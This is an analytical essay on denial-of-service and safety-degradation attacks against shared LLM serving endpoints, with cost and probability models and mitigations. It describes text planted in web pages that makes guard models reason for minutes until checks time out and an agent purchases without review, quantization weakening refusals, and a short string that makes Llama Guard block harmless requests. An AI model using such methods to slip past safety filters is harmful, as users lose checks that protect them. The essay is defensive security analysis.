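Using their tool GRIEF, Zhao and colleagues found a type of valid request that almost stopped a vLLM server from serving anyone else. The attack does not depend on filling the memory. In their test, eight victim clients sent requests to a half-billion-parameter model on an H100 while one attacker repeated this type of request for 47 minutes, with at most one in progress at any time.

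| Phase | Victims' requests served | Median time to first token | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,618 | 12.1 ms | 26.8 ms |
| During the attack | 16 (first token only) | 18.8 s | 30.7 s |
| After | 3,552 | 12.2 ms | 23.4 ms |

The median rose about 1,550-fold. (The paper's summary gives an increase of 1,361 times, which does not match these medians.) The rise in the median understates the harm because it covers only the 16 requests that got a first token. After those, no victim received anything until the attack ended. The server reported no errors and kept working on the attacker's request, but an operator who tracked how long customers waited would have noticed the problem.

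The researchers traced the cause in a separate, equivalent run. The attacker's request added work for the CPU, which prepares each step for the GPU. The operating system then kept pausing the program loop that starts those steps. Every request on the replica depends on that loop, so they all stopped together, and the GPU sat idle between steps. In head-of-line blocking, by contrast, the loop keeps running, and a better scheduler could let other requests through.

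Zhao and colleagues tested a small model on a fast GPU, which they argue makes the result more worrying because the server was not short of resources to begin with. But a small model also makes each GPU step very short, so extra CPU work causes a larger relative delay. A large model might slow down by a smaller factor. The developers had confirmed two of the four slowdowns that GRIEF found, but the published table doesn't show which two.

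### A crash caused by valid requests

GRIEF also found, after about two minutes of testing, a way to crash SGLang when it serves several LoRA adapters. SGLang accepted each request when it arrived alone, and crashed only when requests for the base model and for different adapters arrived close together while the cache was under pressure.

In that situation, the scheduler's record of active adapters stopped matching the adapters that were loaded. The scheduler then assembled a batch that the adapter manager could not accept. An internal check detected the inconsistency and shut down the whole server process. When the researchers replayed the sequence on a fresh server, it crashed in about ten seconds.

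A crash like this would cut off every unfinished answer on the replica and make the replica unavailable until it restarted. An operator might also struggle to find the cause, because the server can process other requests normally between the harmful sequence and the crash, leaving successful answers in the log right up to the failure. Only endpoints that serve adapters are exposed to this fault.

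### When a delay weakens safety

A delay could make users less safe in three ways, for which the evidence differs:

| Route | Demonstrated | Documented as a design | Only conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety filter times out | An agent acts without a check; agents that share a filter delay each other | A major service returns the answer unfiltered | One tenant's load lets a harmful answer through to another |
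| The service switches to a weaker model | One tenant's requests push another onto a fallback; some compressed models refuse less | – | A service switches because of load, and users lose refusals |
| An answer comes too late | Long delays | A robot controller keeps some emergency actions available | A co-tenant's load leads to physical harm |

### Filters that time out

When a safety check times out, a filter that fails open lets the text through, while one that fails closed blocks it.

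The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a guide to the filters in its Azure OpenAI Service, describes a system that fails open. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The reply carries an error marker, which an application can use to detect that the answer was not checked. The pharmacy's chatbot could look for the marker and withhold the text, but only if its programmer knew to add that step.

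The model may still refuse a dangerous question when the filter is unavailable. Suppose the model answers a share *c* of harmful questions, the filter times out for a share *u*, and it misses a share *m* of harmful answers when it does run. If these are independent, the share of harmful questions that get a harmful answer is

*h* = *c* × (*u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*)

With *c* = 2%, *m* = 10% and no time-outs, *h* is 0.2%. If half the checks time out, *h* rises to 1.1%. An overloaded filter matters most when the model rarely refuses and the provider relies on the filter to catch what the model doesn't refuse.

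*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can slow down a filter by making it reason for far too long. The filters studied were language models that check each action an AI agent wants to take. The attacker planted text in material the agent would read, such as a web page. In one test, four agents shared a filter that handled their actions one at a time. After one agent read the planted text, the filter spent more than 12 minutes on that agent's action. The other agents waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%.

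In another test, an agent attempted ten shopping tasks with a 30-second limit on each safety check. When the filter failed open, 17 checks timed out, ten of them in a single task in which the agent entered payment details and submitted the purchase without review. When the filter failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks, down from five before the attack. Ten tasks are too few to measure success rates precisely, but the unreviewed purchase shows that a time-out can remove a safety check.

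However, the agent that acted without review had itself read the attacker's text. Zhou and colleagues did not show an attacker overloading a filter so that another user's action went unchecked. A wait of 113 seconds is well beyond a 30-second limit, so if the waiting agents had used such a limit and it included time in the queue, their actions would have gone through unchecked too. An ordinary customer might also reach a shared filter directly by putting difficult text in their own requests, but nobody appears to have tested this on a commercial endpoint.

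Some services run the filter alongside the model and check the answer as it appears. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures whether such a filter can keep up by dividing its time per decision by the model's average time per token. The results suggest that this kind of filtering is practical. But if other tenants' traffic slowed the filter and not the model, the filter could fall behind. The pharmacy's customer might then read the dangerous part of an answer before the filter flagged it, unless the service held back text until it was checked.

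### Switching to a weaker model

A provider could handle a surge in requests by sending some of them to a smaller model, or to a copy of the main model that stores its numbers with fewer bits (heavier quantization). An attacker who causes the surge might make other users' answers less safe without affecting the main model.

No published evidence seems to show a commercial service doing this in response to load, so the full attack is conjecture. Part of it is realistic, though, because Gao and colleagues showed that one tenant's rejected requests could switch another tenant to a fallback in LiteLLM, and an operator may choose a different model as the fallback.

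The measured effects of quantization vary a lot. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compares five models at three levels of precision on harmful medical requests, similar to those the pharmacy would worry about. Two models became substantially less safe with 4-bit weights. One of them, Meditron-7B, refused 10.2% of the requests at 16 bits and 7.3% at 4 bits. But the five models' refusal rates at 16 bits ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider gap than quantization caused in any one model. Falling back to a different model could therefore change the refusal rate more than falling back to a compressed copy of the same one.

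A server that is short of memory might instead compress the KV cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how this affected responses to 320 harmful prompts. The table gives the share of original refusals that turned into compliance.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% | 5.3% | 12.0% | 72.2% |
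| DeepSeek-7B | 3.0% | 13.3% | 56.6% | 86.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.1% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 82.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.0% | 15.8% | 33.3% | 95.8% |

At 4 bits, Gemma kept nearly all its refusals, while Mistral-7B lost a fifth of them. Mistral's overall refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, because it also began to refuse prompts it had previously answered. *Silent Alarm* (2026) likewise notes, in a review of earlier work, that compression can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse.

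These experiments compared fixed precision settings and did not switch between them during service. A provider that plans to use a compressed copy during busy periods could test that copy's refusals in advance, as it would for any other model.

### Answers that come too late

Some applications need an answer by a certain time. If someone asks the pharmacy's chatbot what to do after taking too many tablets, a correct answer that takes ten minutes may be useless. Delays can also make software fail. In the applications that Gao and colleagues describe, slow models' answers arrive too late to be counted in a vote.

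*AuthGuard-R* (2026) addresses this problem in robots controlled by language models. A separate program must approve each action, and it rejects ordinary actions if anything goes wrong, such as a missing signature or outdated information about the robot's surroundings. But rejecting every action could leave the robot pressing against a person or moving toward one, so the design approves a few emergency actions in advance, including stopping, releasing dangerous pressure and asking a human for help.

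This shows that designers take the danger seriously, but there seems to be no documented case of a co-tenant's load causing such harm. The delays are well demonstrated. Whether they hurt anybody depends on what the application does while it waits, and a robot that can't stop until a remote model responds is dangerously designed even without an attacker.

### Making a filter reject harmless requests

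An attacker can also try to make a safety filter block harmless requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that a string of about 30 characters could make the open filter Llama Guard 3 reject over 97% of them. The string did not look obviously harmful, so a person reading the prompt might overlook it.

But the attacker has to get the string into the victim's prompt by inserting it into the template that the victim's software adds to each request. They could do this, for example, by exploiting a security flaw or tricking the victim into installing a doctored template. The researchers also made ChatGPT models refuse harmless requests by fine-tuning them on malicious examples. Fine-tuning on only 20 examples made a model refuse 78% of requests. This version leaves the victim's prompt alone but requires influence over the model's training, so ordinary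 API access is not enough for either attack.

Overloading a shared filter that fails closed could have much the same effect without this access. The filter would block the pharmacy's harmless questions because it could not check them in time, not because it misclassified them.

### Fair scheduling

Serving requests in order of arrival favors whoever sends the most. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter, which updates a total of the service each customer has received with every token. It gives the next place to the waiting customer with the lowest total.

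Suppose the attacker's counter stands at 40,000, a translator's at 5,000 and the pharmacy's at 2,000. The pharmacy goes next, however many requests the attacker has already queued. A customer who has been away all morning might return with a counter of only 100 and could then hold up everyone else while catching up. To prevent this, the scheduler raises a returning customer's counter to the lowest total among those already waiting:

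*c*ᵢ ← max(*c*ᵢ, minⱼ *c*ⱼ)

In this example, the returning customer would start at 2,000, level with the pharmacy.

Token counts are an imperfect measure of what a customer uses. *Equinox* (2025) points out that customers with equal token totals can receive very different service, depending on whether they send many short requests or a few long ones. It therefore proposes two counters, one for the service customers experience and one for the resources they consume.

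Wang and colleagues expect fair scheduling to remove most of the head-of-line blocking in Fill and Squeeze. Letting small requests skip ahead of one that does not fit would also help. Neither change would free the memory that running requests already hold, so later tokens could still be slow. A strict scheduling policy could also starve honest customers with long documents. No scheduling rule would stop the starvation that GRIEF found, because the scheduler cannot choose the next request while the loop it runs in is paused. The developers would have to limit the extra CPU work that a request can cause or move that work out of the shared loop.

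### Limits for each tenant

Most providers limit how many requests or tokens a customer can send per minute, and some limit how many requests can run at once. The attacker in GRIEF's test never had more than one request in progress, so even a limit of one request at a time would not have prevented the attack. Fill and Squeeze needs more traffic, but an attacker could spread it over several accounts.

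Wang and colleagues suggest limiting how much cache memory each customer can hold, with a single limit across all the accounts that a person or company controls. If the replica has 12 GB of cache and each customer can use at most 3 GB, the attacker cannot fill it alone. But at the 800 KB per token that Kwon and colleagues report, 3 GB holds only 3,750 tokens, so the limit would shut out many customers with long documents. A provider could let them borrow unused memory if it could take the memory back when others needed it.

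A firm cap on answer length also makes it harder to fill the memory. The provider can release tokens in groups instead of one at a time, which hides the delays that reveal how full the cache is. The attacker could still send requests without knowing this, but the attack would be less efficient.

### Filters that fail closed

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that keeps coding assistants from sending out confidential data. The filter blocks the prompt if the check exceeds a time limit (ten seconds by default), if the network fails, or if the reply is unclear. The reasoning is that a leak cannot be undone, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences the programmer.

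This protects the data but makes the filter an easier target for someone who just wants to stop the service. The two ways of failing are rarely equally bad, so Zhou and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the attacker wins whichever way the filter fails. If the filter for the pharmacy's chatbot times out, the chatbot can show a fixed message that tells the customer to call a pharmacist. The customer is inconvenienced but does not get unchecked advice about a dangerous dose.

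Providers can also make the filter harder to overload. Zhou and colleagues found that a more capable filter sometimes reasoned for even longer, and that an existing detector for malicious instructions did not recognize their planted text. But the planted text alone did not slow a filter trained to give only a brief analysis and a verdict. The researchers could slow it only by forcing it to continue past the point where it would normally stop, which an ordinary customer presumably could not do. Enough requests can still overload a filter that gives short answers, so a provider would also need to limit how much of the filter's capacity one tenant can use.

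## What an attack costs and how it grows with the endpoint

Banterhearts Research Lab claims that its flooding attack has an attack surface as broad as the API itself, needs only a few hundred calls a minute, and causes victims unbounded losses. The lab gives no calculation, but its results and providers' published prices and limits are enough to test these claims. The number of calls is realistic, but the other two claims are exaggerated for refusals. A fault that lets one customer stall a whole replica comes much closer to justifying them.

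### How much of an endpoint is exposed

An API usually gives access to many models, and requests for different models do not share a batch. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and several older models, most of them at several speeds. Customers who want their data processed in a particular region pay 10% more. An attacker has to use the same model as the victims and pay its price, and may have to match their region and speed.

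An endpoint with more tenants has more possible victims, but it also has more replicas. If a provider keeps about 32 requests in each batch, one request from the attacker shares its batch with about 31 others at any moment, whether the endpoint has ten tenants or ten thousand. One tenant can serve many people, though. The pharmacy has one key, and everybody who uses its chatbot is exposed through it.

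Providers do not seem to publish how many replicas they run, but their rate limits allow a rough estimate. According to DeepSeek's *Rate Limit*, a customer with a raised quota can have up to 2,500 requests in progress on the company's flash model for each user ID the customer sends. With batches of 32 to 256, the range Banterhearts Research Lab gives for production, 2,500 requests would fill 10 to 78 replicas. If DeepSeek can honour that limit for several customers at once, the endpoint probably has at least dozens of replicas.

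The features a provider enables also matter, because each adds something that requests share. Prefix caching adds shared blocks of memory, and adapters add a record of whose weights are loaded. If customers can ask for several completions (alternative answers to one prompt), a single call can take several places in the batch. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens and the main model checks them together, so the server must also track tokens it may discard.

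Features can also fail in combination. Four features that can each be on or off give 16 configurations to test. The SGLang crash that Zhao and colleagues found occurred only when four conditions were present at once, and the server handled each one separately. They also cite a study in which more than 35% of the bugs in serving programs caused something other than a crash, so operators can't rely on noticing them.

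Endpoints differ in which features an attack could exploit. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it as unsupported for that model, so a fault in how customers' adapters are handled would probably have little effect there. Prefix caching, however, is on by default for every OpenAI model that supports it.

### The chance of sharing a replica

Suppose that a load balancer sends each request to one of *R* replicas at random, and that the attacker has *m* requests in flight, meaning accepted but not yet finished. The chance that at least one of them is on the victim's replica is

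*P* = 1 − (1 − 1/*R*)ᵐ

With 100 replicas and 50 requests in flight, this is about 39%. The number in flight is calls per second multiplied by how many seconds each call lasts, so an attacker who makes 300 calls a minute, or five a second, has 50 in flight if each lasts ten seconds. The lab is therefore right that a few hundred calls a minute can put an attacker's request on the same replica as a large share of the victims.

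The lab's flooding experiment required seven hostile neighbours rather than one. Holding seven places on each of 100 replicas takes at least 700 requests in flight. If those requests were assigned at random, they would spread unevenly, and about 45% of the replicas would have fewer than seven. To get seven or more on 95% of the replicas, the attacker would need nearly 1,200 requests. The number of requests needed rises in proportion to *R*, and so does the number of people exposed, as long as each replica is equally busy.

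The formula gives the chance at a single moment. If the victim's answer also takes ten seconds, about 100 of the attacker's requests overlap with it in time, and the chance that the victim's request meets at least one of them rises to 63%. For refusals, the chance at a single moment is the better estimate, because the first few words of the answer usually determine whether the model refuses.

Other ways of routing requests change how the attacker's requests are distributed but leave the average at *m*/*R* per replica. A balancer that always picks the least busy replica might spread 50 requests over 50 replicas, so that half of the victims would share a replica with one attacker request. Sticky routing, which keeps sending a customer to the same replica, might put all 50 on one replica, where they would affect only 1% of victims but each of those victims would share the replica with all 50.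 Under random assignment, the chance of finding seven or more of the 50 on a given replica is less than one in a million.

Cache-aware routing also concentrates requests on individual machines, but only up to a limited rate. OpenAI explains in its prompt caching guide that cached values stay on individual machines. Within an organization, it routes requests according to the load, a hash of their first tokens, and a key that the customer can set. Above about 15 requests a minute, some may overflow to other machines. At 15 a minute, an attacker who repeated the same opening would need each request to last 28 seconds to hold seven places on one machine.

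The guide does not say whether requests with the same opening go to the same machine when they come from different organizations. If they do, an attacker who knows the pharmacy's instructions could copy them to reach the machine that serves the pharmacy. This would help most with attacks that need several requests on the same machine. The SGLang crash took dozens of events on one server, and if requests are assigned at random among 100 replicas, the chance that even five all land on the same one is one in 100 million.

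### What rate limits allow

OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives flooding by a malicious customer as one reason for having limits. The limits rise with what a customer has paid. An account that has paid $5 is in Tier 1, which allows 500 requests a minute to GPT-6 Astra, while one that has paid $1,000 is in Tier 5, which allows 15,000.

Other companies limit different things. Anthropic caps requests, input tokens and output tokens separately (*Rate limits*). SiliconFlow, which hosts other developers' models, sets limits ranging from 1,000 to 10,000 requests and from 50,000 to 5 million tokens a minute (*Rate limit and upgradation*). DeepSeek limits the number of requests in flight, which is the number that matters for this attack.

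The table converts these limits to a common measure, on the assumption that each call has 100 input tokens and 400 output tokens and lasts ten seconds, which is 40 output tokens a second. The Anthropic figures are for one usage tier, and the DeepSeek figures are for one user ID on an account with a raised quota.

| Endpoint | Limit reached first | Most requests in flight | Accounts or IDs needed for 700 |
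|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, Tier 1 | 500 requests a minute | 83 | 9 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, Tier 5 | 15,000 requests a minute | 2,500 | 1 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 100,000 output tokens a minute | 42 | 17 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 400,000 output tokens a minute | 167 | 5 |
| SiliconFlow, lowest limits | 50,000 tokens a minute | 17 | 42 |
| SiliconFlow, highest limits | 10,000 requests a minute | 1,667 | 1 |
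| DeepSeek, flash model | 2,500 in flight | 2,500 | 1 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 500 in flight | 500 | 2 |

An attacker could easily get around a limit on requests alone by asking for longer answers. GPT-6 Astra can write up to 128,000 tokens, which at 40 tokens a second would hold a place in the batch for 53 minutes. If the attacker could get answers that long, about one call a minute would keep 50 requests in flight. Token limits make this harder. OpenAI counts a request as the larger of the maximum answer length the customer sets and its own estimate from the text, so each of these calls would use about a quarter of Tier 1's 500,000 tokens a minute.

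Spending caps stop an attacker sooner. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so sending 300 of the calls assumed in the table every minute would cost $378 an hour. At that rate, an attacker would reach OpenAI's $100 monthly cap for a Tier 1 account in 16 minutes. Holding 700 places would cost about $5,300 an hour, which would exhaust the $5,000 monthly cap of a Tier 4 account within the hour and the $200,000 cap of a Tier 5 account in less than two days.

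A sudden flood is also harder to carry out than a gradual one. OpenAI can reject requests from a customer whose traffic grows too quickly, even if the traffic is within the other limits. Its rule of thumb for customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute is to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 40 million, the Tier 5 limit for GPT-6 Astra, would take over two hours.

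An attacker can get around usage limits by opening more accounts but not by creating more keys, because OpenAI sets its limits for each organization and SiliconFlow for each account. A provider therefore has to recognize accounts that belong to the same person, for example by their payment details. None of these costs would deter someone who uses stolen cards or other people's keys.

In January 2025, DeepSeek told customers that it did not limit their request rate, but that they might have to wait when its servers were busy. Willison (2025) called DeepSeek's API the only hosted model API he had seen without rate limits.

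### The price of one changed answer

The expected number of extra unsafe answers per hour is

*H* = *V* × *s* × *q* × *δ*

where *V* is the number of requests that victims send in an hour, *s* the share that are in a batch with the attacker, *q* the share that are safety-sensitive, and *δ* the rise in the chance of an unsafe answer.

Suppose victims send 10,000 requests an hour, of which 25% share a batch with the attacker and 1% are safety-sensitive. An attacker with 50 requests in flight would reach that 25% on an endpoint with about 175 replicas. When the neighbouring requests were jailbreaks, the flooding experiment had a net loss of eight safe answers in 1,404, or 0.57 percentage points. At that rate, *H* is 0.14 extra unsafe answers an hour, or about one every seven hours.

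At 300 calls a minute, the attacker makes 18,000 calls an hour. If each call uses 500 tokens at GPT-6.2 Sol's input price of $2 per million, the attack costs $18 an hour, or about $126 per changed answer.

The $18 figure is too low, because output from GPT-6.2 Sol costs $10 per million tokens and a request stays in the batch mainly by producing output. With 100 input and 400 output tokens per call, the hour costs about $76. The same calls would cost $302 on GPT-6.2 Astra, and about $2 on the small GPT-6 Luna at OpenAI's discounted Flex rate. The attacker has to use the same model as the victims, so they can't choose the cheapest one.

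The 0.57-point figure overstates the effect on a busy server, where the pharmacy's request would have had neighbours even without the attacker. Replacing harmless neighbours with jailbreaks lost only one answer in 1,404, or 0.07 points.

But both figures would be about 4.5 times as large if the neighbours affected only the 22.1% of answers confirmed to have shared a batch.

| Comparison | Change in unsafe answers | Extra unsafe answers per hour | Cost of each, at $18 an hour | Cost of each, at $76 an hour |
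|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks against an idle server | 0.57 points | 0.14 | $126 | $531 |
| The same, if only confirmed answers were affected | 2.6 points | 0.64 | $28 | $117 |
| Jailbreaks against harmless neighbours | 0.07 points | 0.018 | $1,011 | $4,246 |
| The same, if only confirmed answers were affected | 0.32 points | 0.081 | $223 | $938 |

These prices are all uncertain. The difference between the effects of hostile and harmless neighbours was too small to distinguish from zero, so an attacker might pay for months and change nothing, or even make answers slightly safer. The lab also aimed for seven hostile neighbours, but more than 85% of the affected victims in this example would have only one.

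The prices depend heavily on how busy each replica is. Ten thousand requests an hour across 175 replicas is only about one a minute for each. If every replica instead had 32 requests from victims in its batch, each lasting ten seconds, it would handle 11,520 an hour, and the endpoint about two million. The attacker's 50 requests in flight would still reach a quarter of the replicas. Even at 0.07 points, the attack would cause 3.6 extra unsafe answers an hour, at about $21 each.

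The number of replicas matters much less. When *m* is small compared with *R*, the share of victims reached is roughly *m*/*R*. If each replica handles *v* requests an hour, the endpoint handles *vR*, so

*H* ≈ *vR* × (*m*/*R*) × *q* × *δ* = *v* × *m* × *q* × *δ*

and *R* cancels out. If it costs *p* to hold one place in a batch for an hour, each changed answer costs about *p* ÷ (*v* × *q* × *δ*), however large the endpoint is. A larger endpoint gives a richer attacker more people to harm, but the price per person stays about the same.

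The $21 figure assumes that one hostile request among 32 others has as much effect as seven hostile requests out of seven, which is very doubtful. Adding one request to a busy batch would probably restore about as many refusals as it removed.

The number of changed answers also has an upper limit. In the example with 10,000 requests, only 25 safety-sensitive ones share a batch with the attacker each hour, so at most 25 answers an hour could become unsafe. More than 99% of the lab's own labels stayed the same with jailbreaks as neighbours, although it writes of "degraded safety on every co-batched request". The harm from a single answer is harder to bound. If the pharmacy's customer takes a dangerous dose because of one, the damage far exceeds the attacker's bill.

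### Attacks that do not need a flood

An attacker who wants to fill the cache memory has to fill it on every replica, so the cost grows with the number of replicas. Suppose a replica's cache holds a million tokens and each prompt stays in it for a minute. At $2 per million tokens, keeping the cache full costs $120 an hour for one replica and $12,000 an hour for 100. Filling 100 replicas also takes 100 million tokens a minute, two and a half times what a Tier 5 account can send to GPT-6 Astra.

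Providers' prices already reflect some of this pressure on memory. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens. Repeating a cached prompt costs only 5% of the normal input price on GPT-6.2 Sol, but it would do little to fill the memory because the requests on a replica could all read the same copy.

A software fault can make the harm far greater than the cost. In the starvation that Zhao and colleagues found, one client with one request at a time almost stopped a server from answering anyone else. At the prices and speeds assumed above, one place in a GPT-6.2 Sol batch costs about $1.50 an hour. If an attack of this kind stopped a replica that would otherwise have answered 11,520 requests, each lost answer would cost the attacker about a hundredth of a cent. (This only illustrates the scale, since nobody has shown that OpenAI's servers have such a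 fault.)

An attacker trying to stall the whole endpoint would still need more requests as *R* grew. With random assignment, it would take about 300 requests in flight to reach 95% of 100 replicas. But a single request is enough to harm everyone on one replica. A balancer that steers new requests away from slow replicas would limit the damage to requests already there, while one that ignores waiting times would keep sending new requests to the stalled replicas.

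When all the replicas depend on one shared part, the cost doesn't have to grow with *R*. A poisoned answer in a semantic cache can reach every user who asks the question, and a cooldown at a gateway can block every user from a backend, however many replicas it has. In the test on LiteLLM, the requests that caused the cooldown never reached a model, so no model provider would have charged for them.

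Most of the effort in such an attack probably goes into finding the fault. The programs that Zhao and colleagues tested are open source, so an attacker can search on their own machine, where no provider will notice, and then try the result on any endpoint that runs the same version. However, a correct software update can end the attack, whereas an attacker can always continue a flood by buying more tokens. Zhao and colleagues say that the severity of a fault on a real service depends on the service's tenant isolation, batching policy, rate limits, monitoring and recovery.

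### Buying isolation

A customer can pay for more separation from other tenants, but some products that sound like separation only guarantee throughput. With OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, an enterprise customer buys a fixed amount of use per minute at list price, and that amount stays available at peak times. At the $2 a minute in OpenAI's example, this costs $86,400 for 30 days. The tier would help against delays caused by other tenants' traffic, but OpenAI does not promise separate machines, so the customer's requests may still be batched with other customers' requests.

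OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, which covers models released before GPT-5.6, is similar. Customers buy a set number of tokens per minute on one model version for at least 30 days, and get faster and steadier responses than on the ordinary service.

A dedicated replica keeps other tenants out. OpenAI's *Reserved Capacity*, an undated page that may describe an old offer, contrasts dedicated instances with shared capacity. It lists terms of three months or one year, with a discount of about 15% for the one-year term. The customer could also choose how to trade speed against throughput and when to update the model.

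The cost of a dedicated replica is hard to justify for a small customer. At an assumed $30 an hour, the pharmacy would pay $21,600 for 30 days. If it received 100,000 questions in that time, each with 100 input and 400 output tokens, they would cost $420 on the shared GPT-6.2 Sol endpoint. The pharmacy would pay about 50 times as much for the replica, mostly for idle GPUs. A company busy enough to keep the replica full would pay a much smaller premium, or none.

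A dedicated replica also doesn't protect against attackers among the customer's own users. Someone who sends one message through the pharmacy's chatbot has about a 1% chance of reaching the replica serving a given victim on a shared endpoint with 100 replicas, but a 100% chance if the pharmacy has only one replica. A regional endpoint might have a milder version of this problem. It presumably has fewer replicas than the global one, so an attacker in the same region would be more likely to share one with the victim.

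Per-tenant partitioning is cheaper, though it separates less. OpenAI lets a business give each customer a separate cache key, which stops customers from probing each other's cached prompts. The business then pays to store the same instructions once for each customer. Suppose the pharmacy's instructions are 2,000 tokens long and each customer asks three questions within half an hour. On GPT-6.2 Sol, a cache write costs $2.50 per million tokens and a read costs $0.10. With separate keys, each customer needs one write and two reads, which cost $5.40 per 1,000 customers, compared with $0.60 for three reads per customer from a shared cache that is always warm.

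So this protection costs the pharmacy about half a cent per customer. But OpenAI describes the keys only as a way to separate caches, and customers with different keys may still share batches, memory and a scheduler. DeepSeek uses the user ID to separate scheduling and content-safety handling as well as caches. For an ordinary account, though, it counts concurrent requests across all users together.

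The pharmacy can also set its own limits. OpenAI advises businesses to cap each user's daily, weekly or monthly usage, and to block or review anyone who exceeds the cap. If the pharmacy also allowed each person only one question at a time, an attacker would need many accounts to fill a batch through its chatbot, but one person could still trigger a fault that requires only a single request.
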